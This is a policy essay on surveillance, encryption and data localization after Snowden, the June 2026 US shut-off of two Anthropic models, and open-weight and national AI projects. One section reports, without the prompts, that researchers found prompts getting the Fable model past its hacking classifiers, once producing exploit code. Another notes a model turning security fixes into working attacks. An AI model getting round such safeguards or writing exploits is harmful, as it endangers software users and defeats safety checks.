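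When Ana sends Ben a message with end-to-end encryption, only their phones have the keys, so a court order to the company won't produce the text. To read it, a spy agency would have to break into one of the phones or find a copy that Ana had backed up to a cloud service without the same protection.

The company still knows some things about its users. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes a grand jury subpoena that the messaging service Signal received in October 2026. Signal could supply only the account's creation time and the date of its last connection. Other services keep more, such as records of who contacted whom.

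Encryption in transit keeps eavesdroppers from reading users' data, but the company can still read it, as can any government able to order the company to hand it over. End-to-end encryption also prevents the company and those governments from reading it.

### How encryption spread

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet, took up the subject within weeks. In May 2014 it published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which formally states that mass surveillance is a technical attack and that designers should resist it where possible. Designers must be able to explain how they considered surveillance and justify their decisions (quoted in the blog post *Pervasive Monitoring is an Attack*, 2014), but they don't have to encrypt everything.

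Stephen Farrell, who then helped to manage the IETF's work on security, recalls this period in an essay in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, by Farrell, Badii and colleagues. The final discussion of the short statement ran to more than 1,000 emails, because some participants agreed with the message but objected to making it official. In 2014 engineers also began a new version of TLS, the standard that encrypts most web connections, mainly to fix known flaws. The new version also hid more of the opening exchange between a browser and a website, a change Farrell calls a fairly direct result of the disclosures. Most email travelled between mail servers unencrypted in 2013, but more than 90% was encrypted a decade later.

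To offer an encrypted connection, a website needs a certificate, which lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificates usually cost money and were a nuisance to install. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing them free and automatically. Google also pressed sites to encrypt by having its Chrome browser label unencrypted pages "not secure", at first only those that asked for passwords or card numbers and, from 2018, all of them.

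Mozilla's measurements from its Firefox browser, which Let's Encrypt publishes, give the share of page loads that used encryption:

| Date | Encrypted page loads |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | under 30% |
| End of 2015 | about 40% |
| January 2017 | about 50% |
| End of 2017 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| Since about 2020 | roughly 80% |

In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, which protected most of the data on an iPhone with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple said it could no longer unlock such phones for the police. Google promised the same for Android that month, but encryption slowed some phones down, so Google required it only on sufficiently fast new models from late 2015. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help the agency break into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to get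 into the phone.

WhatsApp made the largest single change. It began adding end-to-end encryption in November 2014, using software from the makers of Signal, and completed the rollout in April 2016. More than a billion people, most of whom had presumably never asked for encryption, then had it by default.

### How much was coming anyway

Much of this work began before the Snowden disclosures. Gmail encrypted its connections by default from 2010, and Facebook started to do so for its American users in 2012. Apple's iMessage had end-to-end encryption when it launched in 2011. The founders of Let's Encrypt began planning it in 2012 and incorporated the organisation behind it in May 2013, a few weeks before the first Snowden story. In 2012, Google approved a plan to encrypt the links between its data centres, and it accelerated the work in June 2013.

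Motives are also hard to separate. WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum attributed the app's encryption partly to his childhood in the Soviet Union, where people couldn't speak freely.

Farzaneh Badii, another contributor to Farrell and colleagues, thinks the disclosures mostly sped up changes that were already under way. Engineers already knew about the weaknesses that the NSA used, but many believed that watching everybody all the time would cost too much to be practical. The documents proved them wrong. Badii's best example is the encryption of DNS queries, the requests a device sends to look up a website's address. Before 2013, engineers would have argued over whether this was worth the expense.

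The Firefox figures support a similar conclusion. Encryption spread fastest between 2015 and 2018, when certificates had become free and browsers had begun to warn people about unencrypted sites, rather than in the months when the scandal was front-page news. Snowden's disclosures probably made these projects easier to fund and harder to oppose. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained many solutions that companies could adopt without waiting for Congress.

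### Keeping data at home

Governments could respond to NSA surveillance with data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. In July 2014 Russia passed a law requiring companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. The law took effect in September 2015, and in November 2016 Russia blocked the networking site LinkedIn for not complying.

Brazil considered something similar after learning that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company, Petrobras. Her government tried to add a clause to an internet rights bill already before Congress that would let it make companies such as Google and Facebook store Brazilians' data in Brazil. The companies and some of the government's own allies objected, and in March 2014 the government dropped the clause to get the rest of the bill passed. The final law instead requires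 foreign companies that serve Brazilians to obey Brazilian privacy law wherever they keep the data, which gave Brazil more power over how they handle it.

In the European Union, the disclosures affected data transfers mainly through the courts. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. Since 2000, the Safe Harbour arrangement had let American companies meet this requirement by promising to follow certain privacy principles. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that these promises meant little if the NSA could obtain Facebook's data. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in October 2015 and struck down Safe Harbour.

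The EU and the United States negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in July 2020. It found that American surveillance law, including the provision behind PRISM, allowed more spying than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court. The ruling let companies keep using standard contracts approved by the European Commission, provided they checked that the data would be safe. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that relied on such contracts. A third arrangement took effect that July, after President Biden limited surveillance by executive order and created a new review court. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

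These rulings made it riskier to send data from Europe to America, though they did not require anybody to keep it in Europe. They also gave a foreign court recurring influence over a flow of data that American companies and agencies had treated as theirs to manage. The US government twice had to offer new protections to restore the transfers.

Localization has become more common since then. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes it, counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a narrower definition and found 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than half were less than a decade old, so a large minority predated Snowden. Countries also had other motives, such as helping local businesses or giving regulators easier access to payment records. Badii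 says in Farrell and colleagues that the disclosures did not make authoritarian governments, or to some extent democratic ones, less eager to put borders on the internet, and that some governments argued for more sovereignty over data.

### Localization and domestic surveillance

*Data Nationalism* (2015), by the legal scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên P. Lê, argues that a country may expose its citizens to more surveillance by moving their data home. The paper reviews localization laws and proposals from around the world.

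They doubt that localization keeps the NSA out. The agency can hack computers in other countries, and American law restricts its spying abroad less than its spying at home. Many governments also share intelligence with it. A local company that wins customers only because the law excludes foreign competitors may have weaker security than Google. Storing a country's data in a few places also gives hackers an obvious target.

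Localization does help the country's own government. Suppose the police in an authoritarian state want the emails of an opposition journalist who uses an American service. If the servers and staff are in California, the police have to ask the US government for help, which it may refuse. A review group that President Obama appointed in 2013 found that such requests took about ten months on average. If the servers are in the capital, the police can go there with an order and threaten to arrest the local manager if the company refuses. In 2016 Russia openly tied data storage to surveillance with another law, which required telecoms and internet companies to store the contents of messages for up to six months and help the security service decrypt them.

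Localization therefore spreads power among more states, but also gives each state more power over its own residents. More governments can get data they once needed Washington's cooperation to obtain, but the journalist is worse off. Chander and Lê's argument applies less well to democracies with independent courts, where residents may reasonably prefer their own judges to a secret American court. The argument also matters less if the journalist uses end-to-end encryption, because the police would find only scrambled text on the server.

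Storing data abroad doesn't by itself put it beyond American law. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, a company subject to US jurisdiction must produce data it controls, even if that data is in another country. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement.

### The surveillance law behind PRISM

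In 2015, after the Snowden disclosures, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to request the ones connected to a particular suspect. Congress let even this narrower power expire in 2020. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who helped journalists interpret Snowden's documents, therefore goes too far when he writes in a publication by Farrell and colleagues that the disclosures did not restrict the US government's authority at all.

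But Congress kept the more important power behind PRISM, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and regularly renewed it, most recently for two years in April 2024. The official estimate of the number of targets almost quadrupled, from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

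Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after a short extension. It had never lapsed before, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) recounts how Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump put Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, in temporary charge of the intelligence agencies. The immediate cause of the lapse was this loss of support, not anger about what Snowden had revealed.

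The spying has continued anyway. The surveillance court reportedly approved the programme in March for one year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. Companies must still comply with them. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a large loss for the agencies. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

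Intelligence officials want the warrantless surveillance law restored. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, supporters in both parties hoped in November to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived, because its Democratic majority would probably demand reforms. Negotiators had not agreed by 18 November. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the law, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

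Most reformers want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected messages for Americans' communications. The FBI has already cut such searches from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that a warrant rule would not protect people outside the United States, who were PRISM's intended targets. They would still have to rely on encryption or their own governments.

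### The European cloud market

Many people expected European customers to leave American cloud companies. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated that the Snowden disclosures could cost those companies between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years.

The American share of the European market grew instead. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM together had 40% of Europe's public cloud market in 2015, according to research by the firm IDC cited by MSPAlliance, an association of technology service companies. Later figures, which exclude IBM and cover more services, come from four releases by the market research company Synergy Research Group: *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021), *European Cloud Providers Double in Size but Lose Market Share* (2021), *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share*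 (2022) and *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025).

| Period | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | European providers |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | 66% | under 16% |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 69% | under 16% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 72% | 13% |
| Mid-2025 | 70% | about 15% |

Sources differ on how far the European share fell. The 2025 release gives 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, while the EU's foreign policy research institute gives 22% in 2017 and 15% in 2024 (EUISS, 2025).

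European companies more than tripled their cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Synergy Research Group attributes their difficulty to the scale of American companies, which were investing about €10 billion in European facilities every quarter. The American share might have grown even faster without Snowden. But if distrust did drive customers away, too few left to stop the three largest companies from gaining ground.

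Demand for alternatives has recently grown. Gartner's *Worldwide Sovereign Cloud IaaS Spending Will Total $80 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecast that European spending on "sovereign" cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026. Months after that forecast, the loss of access to two American AI models gave Europeans another reason to worry. But European providers are still a fraction of the size of the big three, as Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) reported in November.

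### Control on a large company's terms

Users and foreign states gained some control after 2013, but much of it came from the few large companies that already held their data. Apple and WhatsApp users could get better encryption without switching services. In the interview that Slashdot quotes, Wizner thinks officials would privately call the companies' reduced cooperation the biggest effect of the disclosures. Wanting to keep foreign customers gave the companies a commercial reason to resist the government.

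Sometimes a privacy improvement made a large company more important. A device traditionally sent its DNS queries to the user's internet provider, which could see every site the user looked up. Encryption hides the queries from the provider, but someone still has to answer them. When Firefox turned on encrypted DNS for Americans in 2020, it sent their queries to one company, Cloudflare, by default. Farrell acknowledges that encrypted DNS moves points of control and that this remains controversial.

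Large companies were also the ones that could afford to build data centres wherever governments wanted them. Microsoft went further in Germany, where it opened a cloud service in 2016 in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled the customer data. Microsoft could not access the data without the subsidiary's permission. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary one and lacked some of its features, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

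Companies can withdraw the encryption they provide. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest protection for cloud backups to users in Britain, though not elsewhere, after the British government reportedly demanded access to the backups. WhatsApp users similarly depend on Meta to maintain the app's encryption, although removing it from billions of phones would be conspicuous and unpopular.

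Hosted AI is harder to protect this way. WhatsApp can deliver a message without reading it, but a model normally has to process readable text to answer a question. Encrypting the connection to a chatbot therefore stops someone tapping the cable, but the developer or cloud host can still read the conversation. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for large models. Some companies instead run models inside sealed hardware meant to keep their own staff out, though users still have to trust whoever designed the chips and software.

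## The June 2026 shut-off of two AI models and the turn to alternatives

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted its controls 18 days later. Foreign governments already knew from Snowden that the US government could read data they kept with American companies. The shut-off showed them that it could also cut them off from American AI.

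The government had acted because researchers had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards, not because the model had caused a disaster. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to an AI accident, but better evidence of how customers and foreign states react when a government cuts off access.

### From a limited release to a public one

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not test their defences first. About 50 partners used it to search their own code, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about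 two months. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, secured an agreement for access only in early June.

President Trump signed his order on screening new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. He had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the final order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners together with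 officials. All of this is voluntary, and the relevant section states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model but had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Less than three months earlier, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests.

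### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws despite the classifiers, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the government. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes a series of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials. One official later said export controls were a "last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

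At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to let foreign nationals use either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it could make Fable work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every one of them could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight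 model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders made a similar argument. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, later more than 100, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They also warned that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

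### Why a rule about nationality reached everyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence service of a country such as China or Russia.

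The letter included deemed exports, so it covered a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and many requests reach a model through other companies' software, as Greenberg Traurig points out. If a bank builds Fable into a tool for its staff, Anthropic may see only that the requests come from the bank. With the order already in force, the company shut off both models for all users.

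It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never gets the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau itself advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

The government could reply that access lets foreign rivals distil a model by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because export rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks answers useful for cyberattacks might themselves count as controlled technology, but that a ban on all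 foreign use would make sense only if Fable's filters were inadequate.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question.

Many Europeans took the order as an attack on them. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government probably wanted to stop a model it thought unsafe, and that export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This is plausible, since Americans lost access too and the order of 2 June gave officials no power to block a release. But Americans could complain to Congress, while Europeans had to rely on their governments to negotiate with Washington. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the draft preemption bill, sent Lutnick twelve questions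 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

### How access came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable stayed off. Fortune (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

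The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The government had requested this limit but had not issued an export order. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

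The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power.

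In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not needed review by other departments. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). A developer may still decline a review, but it now has reason to fear receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

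The executive branch therefore gained power over access without a new law, much as Posner and Vermeule would predict. Anthropic had said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### What allied governments said, spent and proposed

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* (2026) on 15 June. The note calls the shut-off a "kill switch" and gives two earlier examples. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since Washington sanctioned him in 2025. The council wants governments to favour European suppliers when they buy technology, and to reserve computing power for European models. It also warns that Washington could switch off an American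 service even if it ran in data centres on French soil.

Other governments mostly expressed concern. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the measure showed how vulnerable countries become when they rely too heavily on particular models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the central question for Britain's defence was its own AI capability. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026). ENISA had lost access to Mythos along with everyone else, and Brussels held talks with the White House to restore it, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

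France took the most concrete action. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, quotes him as saying that France "cannot rely solely on the goodwill of certain partners". According to Grosswald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction*, he also promised €655 million more for AI through 2030 and a chatbot for about a million civil servants, built on models from the French company Mistral.

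France had already been testing the chatbot, so the order did not prompt that project, though it may have helped Lecornu win support for it. The €655 million, about $760 million at June's exchange rate, is also modest. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity in a single computer cluster. France's additional spending over more than four years would cover less than three weeks of that rent.

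The largest legislative proposal, the Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, was published on 3 June, before the shut-off. It set a target of €422 billion in public and private investment over ten years. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had not confirmed how to finance this, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. Canada's national AI strategy, which also promised more sovereignty, came out days before the order, so the shut-off strengthened the case for plans both governments already had.

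Europe was also moving closer to the United States. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that by early July the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure AI supply chains. That month the Commission published a plan on cybersecurity and AI that included arrangements for secure access to advanced models. Governments evidently wanted to regain access to the American models while becoming less exposed to a cut-off.

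### A split among the president's allies

Sacks at first defended the directive and said Anthropic could easily resolve the problem. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

After the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, Sacks changed his emphasis. He recalled that Trump had promised to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also quotes investors and executives who disliked having officials decide case by case who could use a model. Several wanted clear federal rules, and one thought government involvement was very important, as long as access stayed broad. They objected mainly to discretion and delay. A predictable federal licence might satisfy some of them, but Washington would still control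 access.

### Whether customers switched

The shut-off gave people who use AI at work an immediate reason to look for alternatives. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup, told AFP that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an option. Another founder, Oren Michels, said no large company now buys from only one AI developer. Both comments appear in eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

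Usage also moved towards open and Chinese models, but the shift began long before June. The first two rows below come from Lambert and Brand. The third comes from eNCA and covers OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The last uses data from Ramp, a payments company that tracks its business customers' spending, reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026).

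| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of cumulative open-model downloads on Hugging Face | 29% (March 2025) | 56% (March 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |
| Combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in OpenRouter use | 55% (January 2026) | 33% (June 2026) |
| Share of businesses buying AI that paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.1% (July 2026) |

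Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, more than ten months before the directive. The three American companies' share of OpenRouter use fell closer to the time of the directive, but the controls were in force for less than three weeks of that period. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models.

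Much of the shift was due to price. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for the strongest version of GPT-5.6, while the Chinese company Z.ai in August announced a price of $0.15 for its GLM-5.3-Flash. A large and capable open model, GLM-5.2, also came out around the time of the shut-off, so some customers would probably have tried it even without the shut-off.

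Two companies publicly moved some of their work to open models that summer. Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen for document reviews that had previously run on Claude. Its chief technology officer said companies could get useful results without ever larger and more expensive models. The legal AI company Harvey, which had built its product on closed American models, based a new one on the Chinese model Kimi K3 and said the new model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on complex legal tasks. Both companies talked about cost or quality, and neither blamed the shut-off in Nolan's account of their announcements.

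Anthropic didn't obviously lose business either. In July, the first month after the controls ended, its share of businesses in Ramp's data rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, the largest gain of any developer. OpenAI's rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%. Fable accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, so most customers presumably didn't depend on it.

The directive may still have changed how companies plan. A lawyer quoted by Bracy advised clients to prepare for AI models becoming unavailable, as they would for other disruptions. A company that follows this advice might test an open-weight model and keep it in reserve, which would add little to download or spending figures until the company needed it.

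The shut-off was also a mild test of whether customers would leave. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so anyone who lost Fable could use a closed American model that was nearly as good. An order covering every Claude model for six months would have forced many more companies to choose a new supplier.

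## Whether open-weight models and national AI projects really move control

A company that switched from Claude to a Chinese open-weight model after the June shut-off would be protected against another such order. It would still need chips, somewhere to run them, electricity and, eventually, a better model. The Brussels think tank CFG warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open weights uncritically will only replace one dependency with another, but this is true of only some of the company's needs.

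### From a closed model to an owned server

Suppose an insurer in Vienna uses a closed American model to read claims. It could switch to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, and run it on its own servers or on an American company's cloud.

| Layer | Closed American model | K3 on an American cloud | K3 on the insurer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
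| Current model | The developer can withdraw it | The insurer can keep a copy | The insurer can keep a copy |
| Cloud | An American company can end the service | An American company can end the service | Not needed |
| Chips | The cloud company owns them | The cloud company owns them | The insurer owns them but must buy replacements |
| Energy | The cloud company arranges it | The cloud company arranges it | The insurer buys it locally |
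| Next model | The American developer decides | Moonshot decides | Moonshot decides |

If the insurer ran K3 on a cloud, it would also rely on a contract between the cloud provider and Moonshot. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't need a cloud company. Its chips keep working if the US government later bans their export, but very few companies make replacements, and the US export rules that cover them can change quickly. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could import, and rescinded them that May.

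### What a large open model needs

A model's parameters are the numbers in its weights file. A trillion parameters stored at four bits (half a byte) each take up about 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone requires seven H100s.

Several current open-weight models are larger than that. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. The investor Tunguz lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 975 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026).

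| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits | 80-gigabyte processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | about 490 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and more for each additional user. Servers usually hold eight processors, so K3 needs at least three servers, or 24 processors. If a processor costs $25,000, that is $600,000 before other equipment and staff. A bank, a large hospital group or a ministry can afford this, but a school or a small firm will rent, which puts it back in the table's middle column.

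Electricity is a smaller obstacle. Three servers of this kind draw up to about 30 kilowatts, about as much as 25 average American homes. Electricity matters far more to a country that wants to train a frontier model or serve millions of people at once.

Users with less money can run smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI available a year or less before. Someone with one good card therefore has a dependable model that is somewhat behind the best.

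### The gap, and the next release

In the latest measurement of the gap between open and closed models, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had been six or seven months before. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Epoch AI's figure of four months for general ability dates from May, before K3 came out.

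The performance gap between open and closed models varies a lot between tasks. Within a day of its announcement, K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for coding the visible parts of websites. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to reducing the gap to a single number because that hides which abilities lag.

The gap would matter less if users could count on the next open model. Moonshot can't take back the K3 weights it published on 27 July, but the company or the Chinese government could withhold the weights of a successor. Sharma thinks users' real dependence is on these future releases. She draws a comparison with Huawei, which equipped much of the world's telephone networks, and says China gained power because everyone had to keep returning to the same supplier.

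How much an organisation needs the next model depends on what it uses models for. A model that reads insurance claims well in 2026 will read similar claims equally well in 2029. Cyber defenders need newer models because attackers keep getting better ones. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A hospital defending itself with a two-year-old model would be at a serious disadvantage.

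Changing models is still fairly easy, which limits the power of any one supplier. Sharma says moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days, and a ministry could retrain on an American model within months. Removing Chinese equipment from rural American phone networks has been much harder. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished after six years.

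She expects switching away from Chinese model families to become harder if adapted models, software tools and trained engineers accumulate around them. Some Chinese companies seem to want this. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a data format it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day it came out. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud. American companies also use similar tactics, and dependence on Chinese models is so far shallow.

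### National projects

Governments outside the United States and China have started many AI projects of their own. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors. The index sorts the projects into computing power, models and data, so a "sovereign" project may cover only one of the layers a country needs.

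One way to test whether open-weight models and national AI projects move control, using Stanford FSI's idea of agency, is to ask whether a country could carry on with what it had chosen to do if a foreign supplier cut it off.

In 2025 Malaysia's government launched what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips. Sharma reports that the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysians could still download DeepSeek's weights, but the government had relied on one foreign country for both the model and the chips, and it backed down under pressure from another.

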